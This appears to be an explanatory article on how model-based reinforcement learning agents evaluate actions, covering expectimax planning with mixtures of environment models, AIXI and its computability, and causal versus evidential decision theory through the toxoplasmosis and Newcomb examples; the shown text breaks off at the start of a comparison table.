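# How a model-based agent evaluates an action: setting it as a hypothesis, simulating, and averaging reward

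## Background: agents, environment models and expected reward

A model-based agent is a decision maker, usually a computer program, that chooses actions by consulting a model of its surroundings. It uses the model to predict what would probably follow each available action, and it prefers the action with the best average result. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living things carry working models of the world in their minds and use them to try out actions before acting. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from reward, turned this idea into algorithms around 1990. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes agents built on large language models that now do something similar in text, simulating the consequences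 of several candidate actions before committing to one.

To evaluate an action in this way, the agent has to suppose that it takes the action, which it can do in more than one way. For example, someone who has had a cough for three weeks may wonder whether to see a doctor. They can ask, "What would happen if I went?" The doctor would examine them and perhaps order an X-ray, and any treatment they need would start sooner, but the visit would not change how serious the illness already was. They can also ask, "What should I believe, given that I go?" People who go to the doctor are generally sicker than people who stay at home, so learning that someone has gone makes it more likely that they are ill.

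The two questions can lead to different choices. In *Causation and Decision Theory* (2021), Judea Pearl gives the example of a patient who cares only about the answer to "what should I believe?" and so might stay at home to lower the probability that they are ill. Philosophers have long disagreed about which question should guide a choice. Causal decision theorists think it should be the question of what the act would bring about, while evidential decision theorists think it should be the question of what the act would be evidence of. Stating either view exactly requires some vocabulary, mostly from reinforcement learning.

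### The loop of action and percept

In the standard setting, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over time.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or return to its base to recharge. Before each choice, it senses whether its battery is high or low. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

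The history, written h, is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. For example, the robot might have searched, found a can and seen that its battery was high, then searched again, found nothing and seen that its battery was low. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy. An environment model takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next percept. Given the robot's history above and the action "search", it might assign a probability of 0.8 to finding a can.

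The policy gives the probability of each action, and the environment model gives the probability of each percept. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence. If the policy searches with probability 0.5, and the model assigns probability 0.8 to the percept "can" after a search, then "search, can" has probability 0.4. In textbooks, the model's predictions often depend only on the current situation instead of the whole history. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the version with full histories, which includes the textbook version as a special case and also covers environments that change over time.

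The environment may also have a hidden state, written s, which the agent cannot see. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015), the hidden state may influence the agent's actions as well as the percepts. The robot and the patient differ in whether the hidden state influences their actions. The number of cans in the next room affects what the robot finds, but if the robot knows nothing about that number, it doesn't affect whether the robot searches. The patient's illness affects what the doctor finds, and it also affects whether the patient goes to the doctor, because it makes the patient feel worse.

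### Averages, conditional probability and Bayes' rule

The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot's battery is low, and searching now has a 0.9 probability of finding two cans (reward 2) and a 0.1 probability of draining the battery (reward −3). (The figures here and below are illustrative.) The expected reward of searching is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5. If waiting brings one can on average (reward 1), searching is the better action, at least for this step.

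Rewards usually matter over more than one step. The total reward from some moment onwards is called the return. Theorists commonly apply a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a reward two steps away counts 0.81 times as much as the same reward now. For an action with long-run effects, "expected reward" normally means the expected return.

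A conditional probability is the probability of one thing among the cases where another thing holds:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with a three-week cough, 100 see a doctor, and 30 of them are seriously ill. The other 900 stay at home, and 20 of them are seriously ill. The probability of serious illness is 50 in 1,000, or 5%, in the whole group. It is 0.03 / 0.10, or 30%, among those who saw a doctor and about 2% among those who stayed at home. These percentages describe which people ended up in which group and don't imply that doctors make people ill. The formula divides by P(A), so the conditional probability is undefined if A has probability zero. This will matter for an agent that is certain it will not take some action.

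An agent can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs when it observes something. For each hypothesis, it multiplies the old probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then divides by the overall probability of the observation.

Suppose the robot, now with a full battery, has one model of the office for busy days, when a search finds a can with probability 0.8, and another for quiet days, when the probability is 0.2. The type of day is the hidden state, and the robot starts by giving each type a weight of 0.5. It searches and finds a can, which had an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The new weight of "busy" is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the new weight of "quiet" is 0.2. The robot can then average the two models with these weights to get a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 that its next search finds another can. An average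 that weights each environment model by the agent's belief in it is called a mixture.

In the robot's calculation, the can was the evidence. The calculation doesn't include the probability that the robot would search, because the search is given in both models, which differ only in what follows it. In the group of coughing patients, however, the act itself was the evidence, since the visit to the doctor raised the probability of illness from 5% to 30%.

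The notation hides this difference because writers use the same vertical bar for both. P(ill | visit) is a conditional probability in the strict sense, so it presupposes a probability for visits and covers only the people who made one. An environment model is also written with a bar, typically as ν(e | h, a) for the probability of percept e after history h and action a, but it needs no probability for the action. It works like a table with one row per action, and one can read any row without knowing how likely that action was to be chosen. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* likewise notes that the bar in its own formula comes from the notation for conditional probability but only indicates that each choice of situation and action has its own set of probabilities.

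### Agents with a model and agents without one

An agent can learn to act well without an environment model. A model-free agent learns action values directly from experience. These are estimates of how much reward tends to follow each action in each kind of situation. A model-free can-collecting robot might store a value of 1.5 for searching on a low battery and 1 for waiting on a low battery, in which case it searches. It can't work out whether a search is likely to end in two cans or in a rescue, because it has kept only the average. The survey *World Models* (2026) contrasts learning how the environment evolves with learning which action brings the most return.

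*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as reversible access to the workings of the environment. In the real world, an agent must carry on from wherever its last action left it. With a model, it can simulate any action in any situation, then go back to where it started and try another. A model can be very simple. If the robot has searched 50 times on a low battery and run flat 5 times, a table of counts gives a flat battery a probability of 0.1, and the robot can consult the table without risking another flat battery. Moerland and colleagues reserve the term "model-based reinforcement learning" for methods that use a model and also learn a lasting policy or value function. Simulating and averaging requires only the model, so "model-based" here describes any agent that chooses actions by consulting one.

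A model-based agent differs from a model-free one in that it predicts percepts step by step and computes the return from them. Both kinds can compare actions by expected return and average over hypotheses. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) constructed a model-free agent that does both. It keeps a mixture of hypotheses about its own future return rather than about the environment, so it can read off the expected return of each action without simulating what will happen. It takes the action with the highest expected return, apart from a small share of random choices that keep it exploring. Kim and Lee proved that such an agent eventually comes as close to optimal as one likes, provided its settings are suitable and its hypotheses include the true one. Until then, all the established optimal agents for general environments had been model-based.

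An agent with a model can predict the results of actions it has seldom tried, and it can learn more from the same experience than a model-free agent can. But a prediction many steps ahead builds on earlier predictions, and errors in those can make the final prediction inaccurate. A model-free agent avoids this problem because it doesn't chain predictions in this way.

### An agent outside its environment

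Everything so far treats the environment as a function that takes an action as input, and the agent as something outside the environment that supplies the action. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He may not know which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. For him, choosing an action means finding the input that leads to the most reward.

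The same picture underlies AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI assigns a weight to every computable environment and plans optimally against the weighted mixture, which no real computer could do. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind and matter, because it adapts its actions to what it perceives but assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

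This separation assumes that the agent influences the environment only through its actions, and that the environment contains no other information about the agent. Everitt and colleagues consider this accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but it often fails for an agent that is a physical part of the world. In their example, looking at cat pictures online may be both a way to put off work and evidence that the air in the room is bad. Demski and Garrabrant give Alexei a counterpart, Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that environment, so it is much less clear what it means for her to compare her options.

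Even where it is reasonable to separate an agent from its environment, someone has to choose the boundary. The textbook rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is that whatever the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore outside the agent. So is the computation of its reward, even if the agent knows exactly how it works, because the agent cannot change it at will. One machine can also contain several agents, and one agent's decisions can be part of another's environment.

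*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that almost any agent allows many plausible boundaries. It gives the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. It also cites a 2019 result by Nan Jiang that the optimal policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn. The question "What would happen if the agent did this?" therefore has a definite answer only once we have specified what the agent is and what its actions are.

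### The procedure in outline

For each available action, the agent sets that action as an input to its environment models without changing its beliefs about the hidden state. It then runs the models forward and averages the reward they predict, weighting each model by the agent's degree of belief in it. Finally, it carries out the action with the highest average.

This procedure is hard to fault for the can-collecting robot, but the example of the patient with the cough already raises the question of when it ranks actions differently from a calculation that treats the action as evidence. Simulating many steps also requires an assumption about what the agent will do later. A model learned from records of how others behaved may reflect who tends to take which actions instead of what the actions do. An agent in Emmy's position is part of the world it models and may be able to predict its own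 choice, so it is not obvious that "setting" an action describes anything it could do.

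## The procedure step by step

A very small example is enough to run the whole procedure by hand. An agent can take action x or y, and it has two environment models, A and B, with weights 0.4 and 0.6. Action x gives a reward of 1 under model A and 0 under model B. Action y gives 0.5 under both. The percept consists only of the reward.

### One step

If the agent will act only once, it proceeds as follows:

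1. It picks one of the available actions and holds it fixed.
2. It asks each model how probable each next percept is, given the history so far and that action.
3. It averages the reward over the percepts within each model, then averages the results across the models, using their weights.
4. It repeats this for every other action, starting from the same weights each time.
5. It takes the action with the highest average.

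The average reward for x is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. For y it is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent takes y.

In symbols, let ν (the Greek letter nu) stand for a model, w(ν | h) for its weight after history h, and r(e) for the reward in percept e. The value of action a is then

Q(h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · Σ_e ν(e | h, a) · r(e)

where the first sum runs over the models and the second over the possible percepts. The weight w(ν | h) depends on the history but not on a. The agent therefore uses 0.4 and 0.6 when it evaluates x, and 0.4 and 0.6 again when it evaluates y.

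The agent can also merge its models into a mixture, written ξ (xi), before it looks at any rewards:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

In the example, the mixture predicts that x will give a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) proves that a mixture of environment models is itself an environment model, so any method of planning with a single model also works with a mixture. The agent gets the same result over one step whether it merges the models first or averages their rewards afterwards, but the results can differ over several steps.

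### Several steps

Now suppose the agent acts twice and wants the largest total reward. It will see the first reward before choosing its second action, and that reward may reveal which model is right. The simulation therefore has to let the second choice depend on the first reward.

If the agent supposes that it takes x first, the mixture gives two possible percepts:

- With probability 0.4 the simulated reward is 1. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of A is 0.4 × 1 / 0.4 = 1, and B drops to 0. At the second step x would now pay 1 and y would pay 0.5, so the best second action is x. The total is 1 + 1 = 2.
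- With probability 0.6 the simulated reward is 0. The weight of A drops to 0 and B rises to 1. At the second step x would pay 0 and y would pay 0.5, so the best second action is y. The total is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

The average for x is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

If the agent supposes that it takes y first, the simulated reward is 0.5 under both models, so the weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6. The second choice is then the same as in the one-step problem, where y has the higher average reward, 0.5 compared with 0.4 for x. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. Taking x first gives a total of 1.1, so the agent takes x first, although x was the worse action over one step. Taking x first lowers the average reward at the first step by 0.1, but raises it at the second step from 0.5 to 0.7.

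The same calculation works for any number of steps. Let Vₖ(h) be the best average total that the agent can get from history h with k steps left. Then

Qₖ(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) · [ r(e) + Vₖ₋₁(hae) ]

Vₖ(h) = max_a Qₖ(h, a)

and V₀ = 0, because no reward remains when no steps remain. Here hae is the history h extended by action a and percept e. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, derives AIXI from this recursion. Computer scientists call the method expectimax, because it alternates between expectations over percepts and maxima over actions. The maxima embody an assumption about the future, namely that the agent will go on choosing whatever then looks best by this same calculation. Other assumptions about later actions are possible and can give other answers.

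The position of each maximum matters. In the two-step calculation, the maximum over the second action comes after the sum over the first percept, so the agent can plan to do one thing after a reward of 1 and another after a reward of 0. Hutter shows that this gives the same result as listing every possible policy in advance, scoring each one and picking the best. In the example there are six distinct plans:

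| Plan | Total under A | Total under B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, then x after a reward of 1 and y after a reward of 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| y, then y | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| x, then y | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| y, then x | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| x, then x | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| x, then y after a reward of 1 and x after a reward of 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

An agent that had to choose both actions at the start would choose y twice. Trying x is worthwhile only if the second action can depend on the first percept.

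### Two ways to get it wrong

Veness and colleagues extend the history with each simulated percept during the search, so that the weights reflect what the agent would know by that point. Keeping the weights at 0.4 and 0.6 until a real percept arrives would simplify the calculation, but the second step would then be worth 0.5 whatever happened at the first. Taking x first would score 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and taking y first would score 1.0, so the agent would take y. It would learn nothing from the real reward of 0.5 and would take y again.

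The other simplification, planning separately in each model and averaging the results, can overestimate what the agent can achieve. Suppose the agent takes y first. If A is right, the best continuation is x, for a total of 1.5. If B is right, the best continuation is y, for a total of 1.0. The weighted average is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.2. For x first, the same method gives 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, so the agent would choose y. But it can't achieve the 1.2, because it would need to know after taking y which model was right, and y provides no information about that.

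Two general results in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explain the error. The first is that the value of a fixed policy in a mixture is exactly the weighted average of its values in the separate models, which is why the last column of the table is correct. The second is that the value of the best policy in a mixture is at most the weighted average of the best values in the separate models. It is usually less, because different models may have different best policies. In the example, an agent that knew the right model from the start would get 2 under A and 1 under B, or 1.4 on average, while an agent that has to find out which model is right gets 1.1.

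### When it pays to find out

The agent in the example tries x because it can use what it learns, not because it has a special drive to explore. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) contrasts this with the exploration bonuses that some learning programs receive, which reward novelty for its own sake. An agent that plans with a mixture gathers information only when it expects the information to lead to more reward, and it stops once it is sure enough about its environment.

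The example is simple enough to calculate exactly when experimenting pays. Suppose the weight of A is p and there are m steps left. If the agent tries x and A is right, it earns 1 at every step. If B is right, it loses one step and earns 0.5 at each of the others. On average it gets pm + (1 − p)(m − 1)/2, compared with m/2 for always taking y. Trying x is better whenever

p > 1 / (m + 1)

The agent needs a weight above 1/2 over one step, above 1/3 over two steps, and above 1/10 over nine steps. A weight of 0.4 lies between 1/3 and 1/2, so the answer changed between one step and two.

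Below the threshold, the agent never tries x. Since y pays 0.5 under both models, the weights never move, and the threshold only rises as the steps run out. If A was right, the agent earns half of what it could have, even though it chose the best policy on average, given the weights it started with. Kim and Lee cite a more general result, a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, every deterministic policy, including AIXI's, has some environment in which, for any margin smaller than 1/4, its expected return never settles within that margin of the best possible return.

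The number of steps to simulate is also a choice. Hutter gives the example of a chess program that receives a reward only when it wins. If it looks only one move ahead, it will play very badly, because nearly every move has the same immediate reward of zero. It needs a horizon much longer than a typical game. With a discount factor, the agent can in principle look ahead forever, but it loses little by stopping after enough steps. For example, with a factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the first 44 steps account for 99% of the largest possible return.

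However, an exact calculation 44 steps ahead is infeasible for most agents, because the number of simulated futures multiplies at every step by the number of actions times the number of percepts. With 4 actions and 10 percepts, looking 10 steps ahead involves about 10¹⁶ futures. Practical systems therefore simulate only a sample of them.

### Percepts before the bar, actions after it

In both versions of the example, simulated rewards could change the weights but the supposed action could not. To show why, it helps to have a notation that keeps actions and percepts apart, which the ordinary bar does not. Hutter's original paper dealt with this by underlining the percepts, which have probabilities, and leaving the actions plain, since they serve only as conditions. Later work uses a double bar:

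ν(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ)

This is the probability that the environment produces the percepts before the bar when the agent takes the actions after it. It is a product with one factor for each percept:

ν(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ) = ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · ν(eₜ | a₁e₁ … aₜ)

There is no factor for the probability of an action, since those factors come from the policy, written π. Kim and Lee write the probability of a whole history as the product of two double-bar terms:

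π(a₁ … aₜ ‖ e₁ … eₜ₋₁) · ν(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ)

In the policy's term, the actions have the probabilities and the percepts are inputs. In the environment's term it is the other way round.

The example shows that an environment model is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. Under model A, the percept "1" has probability 1 after x, and the percept "0.5" has probability 1 after y. The entries for all pairs of action and percept therefore add up to 2, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, warn about this because the technical name for such functions contains the word "conditional". One can turn an environment model into a joint distribution by adding probabilities for the actions, but the model doesn't specify them. Wyeth and Hutter give every action the same probability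 and note that any other choice would do, since the same environment model can be recovered afterwards.

An environment model must also be chronological, which means that the agent's later actions can't affect its earlier percepts. If two sequences of actions agree up to step t, the model must give the same probabilities to the percepts up to step t.

The condition settles what a supposed action can do to the weights. After t − 1 steps, the weight of a model is

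w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(e₁ … eₜ₋₁ ‖ a₁ … aₜ₋₁) / ξ(e₁ … eₜ₋₁ ‖ a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

where w(ν) is the weight at the start. Now the agent supposes that it will take some action aₜ. One could try to work this into the formula by writing aₜ after the double bar, next to the earlier actions. But no new percept has arrived, and the chronological condition says that a later action leaves the probability of the earlier percepts unchanged. The numerator and the denominator both stay as they were, and so does the weight.

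### Where the simulation learns

With the double bar, the whole two-step calculation fits on one line:

max_a₁ Σ_e₁ max_a₂ Σ_e₂ (r₁ + r₂) · ξ(e₁e₂ ‖ a₁a₂)

No step in this formula is labelled as an update. The update becomes visible when one writes out the mixture:

ξ(e₁e₂ ‖ a₁a₂) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂)

When the agent chooses a₂, a₁ and e₁ are already fixed. It weights each model ν by w(ν) · ν(e₁ | a₁), the model's starting weight times the probability it gave to the first simulated percept. Bayes' rule uses the same product. If a₁ is x and the simulated reward is 1, the products are 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for A and 0.6 × 0 = 0 for B. Dividing each by their sum gives the weights 1 and 0 found earlier. If a₁ is y and the simulated reward is 0.5, the products are 0.4 and 0.6, so the weights don't change.

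The action itself does not shift the weights, because the product has no factor for the probability that model ν gives to a₁. The action appears only to the right of the conditioning bar, where it selects which of the model's predictions the agent uses. It can affect how informative the next percept will be, because a reward after x identifies the right model, while a reward after y does not help identify it. But when the agent has supposed x and not yet simulated a reward, the weight of A is still 0.4.

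Including action probabilities in the weights doesn't always change them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* derives the weights from the full probabilities of histories, including the policy, but the policy is the same for every model, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator. It would not cancel if the models assigned different probabilities to the agent's actions. If model A gave action x a higher probability than model B did, treating x as an observed fact would raise A's weight before any reward arrived. Meulemans and colleagues write do(aₜ) for the alternative, in which only percepts update the weights. Expectimax uses this version here.

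### AIXI, the limiting case

An agent with only two models will predict badly if neither is close to the truth. The remedy is to include more models, and AIXI includes every environment that a computer program could generate.

The definition uses a universal Turing machine, U, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. A program q receives the agent's actions as input and prints percepts as output. Being chronological, it has to print each percept before it reads the next action. Let ℓ(q) be the length of q in bits. AIXI's mixture is

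ξ(e₁ … eₘ ‖ a₁ … aₘ) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the sum runs over all programs q that print exactly e₁ … eₘ when they receive a₁ … aₘ. At step t, with a horizon that ends at step m, AIXI takes the action

argmax_aₜ Σ_eₜ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ [rₜ + … + rₘ] · ξ(e₁ … eₘ ‖ a₁ … aₘ)

where "argmax" means the action that achieves the maximum. This is the same expectimax formula as before. The percepts and actions before step t are the real ones, and those from step t onwards are simulated.

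The factor 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the prior, the weight that a program has before any percept arrives. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million. This follows Occam's razor by giving simpler explanations more weight, while still keeping every explanation that fits the evidence. The agent learns by dropping from the sum any program that prints a wrong percept at any past step. Inside the simulation, it likewise drops programs that fail to print a simulated percept. The remaining weights don't add up to 1, but dividing by their total would scale the value of every action equally and leave the choice unchanged.

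The actions play the same role as in the two-model example. They are inputs to U, and the programs don't print them. "Predicting" the agent's actions correctly therefore doesn't increase a program's weight, 2^(−ℓ(q)), and supposing a different action doesn't change it.

Although each program is deterministic, AIXI can handle random environments. An environment that tosses a coin corresponds to a family of programs that share the same rules but contain different lists of coin outcomes. Hutter shows that, up to a constant factor, the mixture of programs equals a mixture of probabilistic environment models in which each model ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)). K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length of the shortest program that computes it.

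Some programs stop, or run for ever, without printing the next percept, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a function a semimeasure instead of a measure, so the models in AIXI's mixture are called chronological semimeasures.

### How well AIXI learns

Veness and colleagues give a version of the main result about learning with a mixture, which bounds the mixture's total prediction error. This total is the squared difference between the true probability of each possible percept and the mixture's probability for it, added up over all percepts and all time. If the true environment is one of the models and starts with weight w, the expected total is at most −ln w, whatever actions the agent takes. For AIXI, this bound becomes K(μ) · ln 2, where μ is the true environment and K(μ) is the length of its shortest description in bits.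 If that length is 1,000 bits, the expected total is at most about 693 however long the agent runs, so the errors must eventually become very small.

The theorem guarantees good predictions about the actions the agent takes, but not about those it rejects, as the two-model example shows. Suppose A is right, so that the bound is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. If the agent takes x, the mixture gives probability 0.4 to a reward of 1, which is certain, and 0.6 to a reward of 0, which is impossible. The squared differences add up to 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, which is within the bound, and after that the agent knows the truth and makes no more errors. If it always takes y instead, its errors are zero from the start, but it never discovers that x gives twice the reward.

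Results like these limit the sense in which AIXI is optimal. Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI when the average is taken over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

The prior also depends on the choice of U, because a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. The difference is at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine emulate the other. Theorists often treat this as negligible because enough evidence will outweigh it, but Genewein and colleagues note that it may matter in practice. It can matter early on. If A's program is two bits longer than B's and there are no other candidates, A gets a weight of 0.2 and a two-step agent will take y. If the two programs are equally long, A gets a weight of 0.5 and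 the same agent will try x.

### Why no computer can run it

The main obstacle to computing AIXI's mixture is that some programs never print their next percept, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that run forever. The infinite number of programs is a lesser problem, since the very long ones have very little weight. An agent that waits for every program to finish may wait forever, but if it gives up on the slow ones, it may discard the program that describes its world. It can instead run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding 2^(−ℓ(q)) each time a program q prints the right percepts. The total rises towards the true value, but the agent never knows how much is still missing.

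Choosing AIXI's action would be limit computable if a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right action, even if nobody could tell when it had settled. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal that is meant to guide practical research. They proved that AIXI, in its standard form with an infinite horizon, does not meet this requirement, for two reasons.

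The first problem is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Either would then be fine, but detecting the tie requires infinite precision, and meanwhile the program's choice may switch back and forth forever. The second problem concerns programs that stop printing percepts. The standard definition of value counts only futures in which percepts keep arriving forever, and no finite computation can establish that they will.

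Leike and Hutter solved both problems and obtained a version of AIXI that is limit computable. Their agent settles for an action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best, so exact ties do no harm. It also calculates values with the step-by-step recursion given above, which counts each reward as it arrives and doesn't require the future to be endless.

Even so, limit computability does not limit how long the computation takes. Hutter's original paper includes a version that considers only programs of at most l bits, each running for at most t steps per action. This version is computable, and Hutter proved that it is at least as good, in a precise sense, as any other agent within the same limits. But its running time per action grows in proportion to t × 2ˡ, so allowing programs 10 bits longer makes it about a thousand times slower. Veness and colleagues made a practical agent by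 replacing the set of all programs with a much smaller class of models and using sampled futures instead of exact sums.

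## Setting an action and treating it as evidence

The environment models used so far contain no probabilities for the agent's own actions, so supposing an action can't change the agent's beliefs. But an agent may know something about what causes its actions. For example, the patient with the cough knows that ill people go to the doctor more often than healthy people. Once a model includes a fact like this, the agent must decide whether to treat a supposed action as evidence.

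### Causal graphs and do(a)

Researchers who study causation often draw such models as causal graphs, which have a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The arrows never form a loop. Each node has a probability for each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of these probabilities, one from each node.

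The graph that Everitt and colleagues use for a single decision has three nodes: the hidden state s, the action a and the percept e. Arrows run from s to a, from s to e and from a to e. In the patient's case, s is the illness, a is the visit and e is what the doctor finds. The graph corresponds to the product

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

P(s) is the agent's belief about the hidden state before it acts, and P(e | s, a) is an environment model that also takes the hidden state as input. The new factor, P(a | s), is the probability of each action in each hidden state.

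Judea Pearl's firing-squad example, which Stern (2016) also uses in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, shows two ways to suppose that something happens. If a court orders an execution, a captain signals to two riflemen, X and Y, who both fire. They fire only on the signal, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. Someone who learns that X has fired can infer that the captain signalled and that Y fired too. But suppose the court has given no order, and something outside the chain of command makes X fire. The prisoner still dies, but the captain has not signalled and Y does not fire.

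Pearl's do-operator describes this outside interference. To work out the effect of do(a), one deletes the factor that normally determines a, which removes the arrows into a from the graph, and puts the chosen action wherever a appears in the other factors. For the three-node graph this leaves

P(s, e | do(a)) = P(s) · P(e | s, a)

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) define an agent's action as setting a variable to a constant, in place of the equation that normally determines it.

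The vertical bar is misleading here too. Following the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, Vassend (2022) points out in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that do(a) is not an event in the original probability distribution, so one cannot condition on it. It stands for a change to the graph, which produces a new distribution. Calculating the effect of do(a) therefore requires knowing which way the graph's arrows point, as well as the probabilities of s, a and e.

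### The two formulas

To predict a percept, the agent adds up over the hidden states. If it sets the action, the probability of percept e is

P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s P(s) · P(e | s, a)

If it conditions on the action, the probability is

P(e | a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · P(e | s, a)

The two formulas differ only in that setting the action uses P(s), while treating it as evidence uses P(s | a). Both use the same environment model and average the rewards in the same way. By Bayes' rule, P(s | a) = P(s) · P(a | s) / P(a), so if an action is more likely in some hidden states than in others, treating it as evidence shifts the weights towards the states where it is more likely.

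Setting an action follows the procedure of the previous section, with P(s) replacing the model weights w(ν | h). Causal decision theorists use P(s) as the weights, and evidential decision theorists use P(s | a).

### The kitten

Everitt and colleagues compare the two calculations on a problem about toxoplasmosis. In an imaginary world, a parasite makes its hosts unwell and also attracts them to cats. The agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting adds 1 to its reward, and having the parasite subtracts 10. Petting doesn't cause infection. Half of all agents have the parasite, and 80% of those who have it would pet the kitten, compared with 20% of those who don't.

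An agent that sets the action gives the parasite a probability of 0.5 in both calculations:

- Petting: 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4
- Not petting: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

An agent that conditions gives the parasite a probability of 0.8 if it pets the kitten and 0.2 if it doesn't:

- Petting: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- Not petting: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

So the agent that sets the action pets the kitten, and the agent that conditions leaves it alone.

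In a group of 1,000 such agents, 500 have the parasite, and 400 of them pet the kitten. Of the 500 without it, 100 do. The value −7 is the average among the 500 who pet the kitten, and −2 is the average among the 500 who don't. Setting the action instead compares the average if all 1,000 petted the kitten, which is −4, with the average if they all left it alone, which is −5. In both cases, 500 would have the parasite.

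A much weaker correlation would produce the same disagreement. An agent that conditions refuses to pet the kitten whenever the probability of the parasite is more than 0.1 higher for those who pet than for those who don't, because 0.1 × 10 equals the pleasure of petting. It would still refuse if infected agents petted the kitten 56% of the time and healthy ones 44% of the time.

The direction of the arrow between the parasite and the petting also matters. Suppose people caught the parasite from kittens, and the probability of each combination of parasite and petting stayed the same. The arrow would then run from a to s. Setting the action would no longer remove the link between them and would give −7 and −2, just as conditioning does. An agent that conditions gets those values in both cases because its formula doesn't use the arrows.

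Philosophers more often discuss a version of this problem in which smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Everitt and colleagues avoid this version because people now know that smoking causes cancer.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known case of this kind in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

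The hidden state is whether the opaque box is full. Everitt and colleagues give each possibility a probability of 0.5 and let the predictor be wrong 1% of the time. If the agent sets the action, the values are

- One box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000
- Both boxes: 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000

(Their calculation for the one-shot problem misprints the value for both boxes as 500,500, but the correct figure appears in their results for a longer version.) If the agent conditions on the action, taking one box makes it 99% likely that the box is full, and taking both makes it 99% likely that it is empty:

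- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

| | Setting the action | Conditioning on the action |
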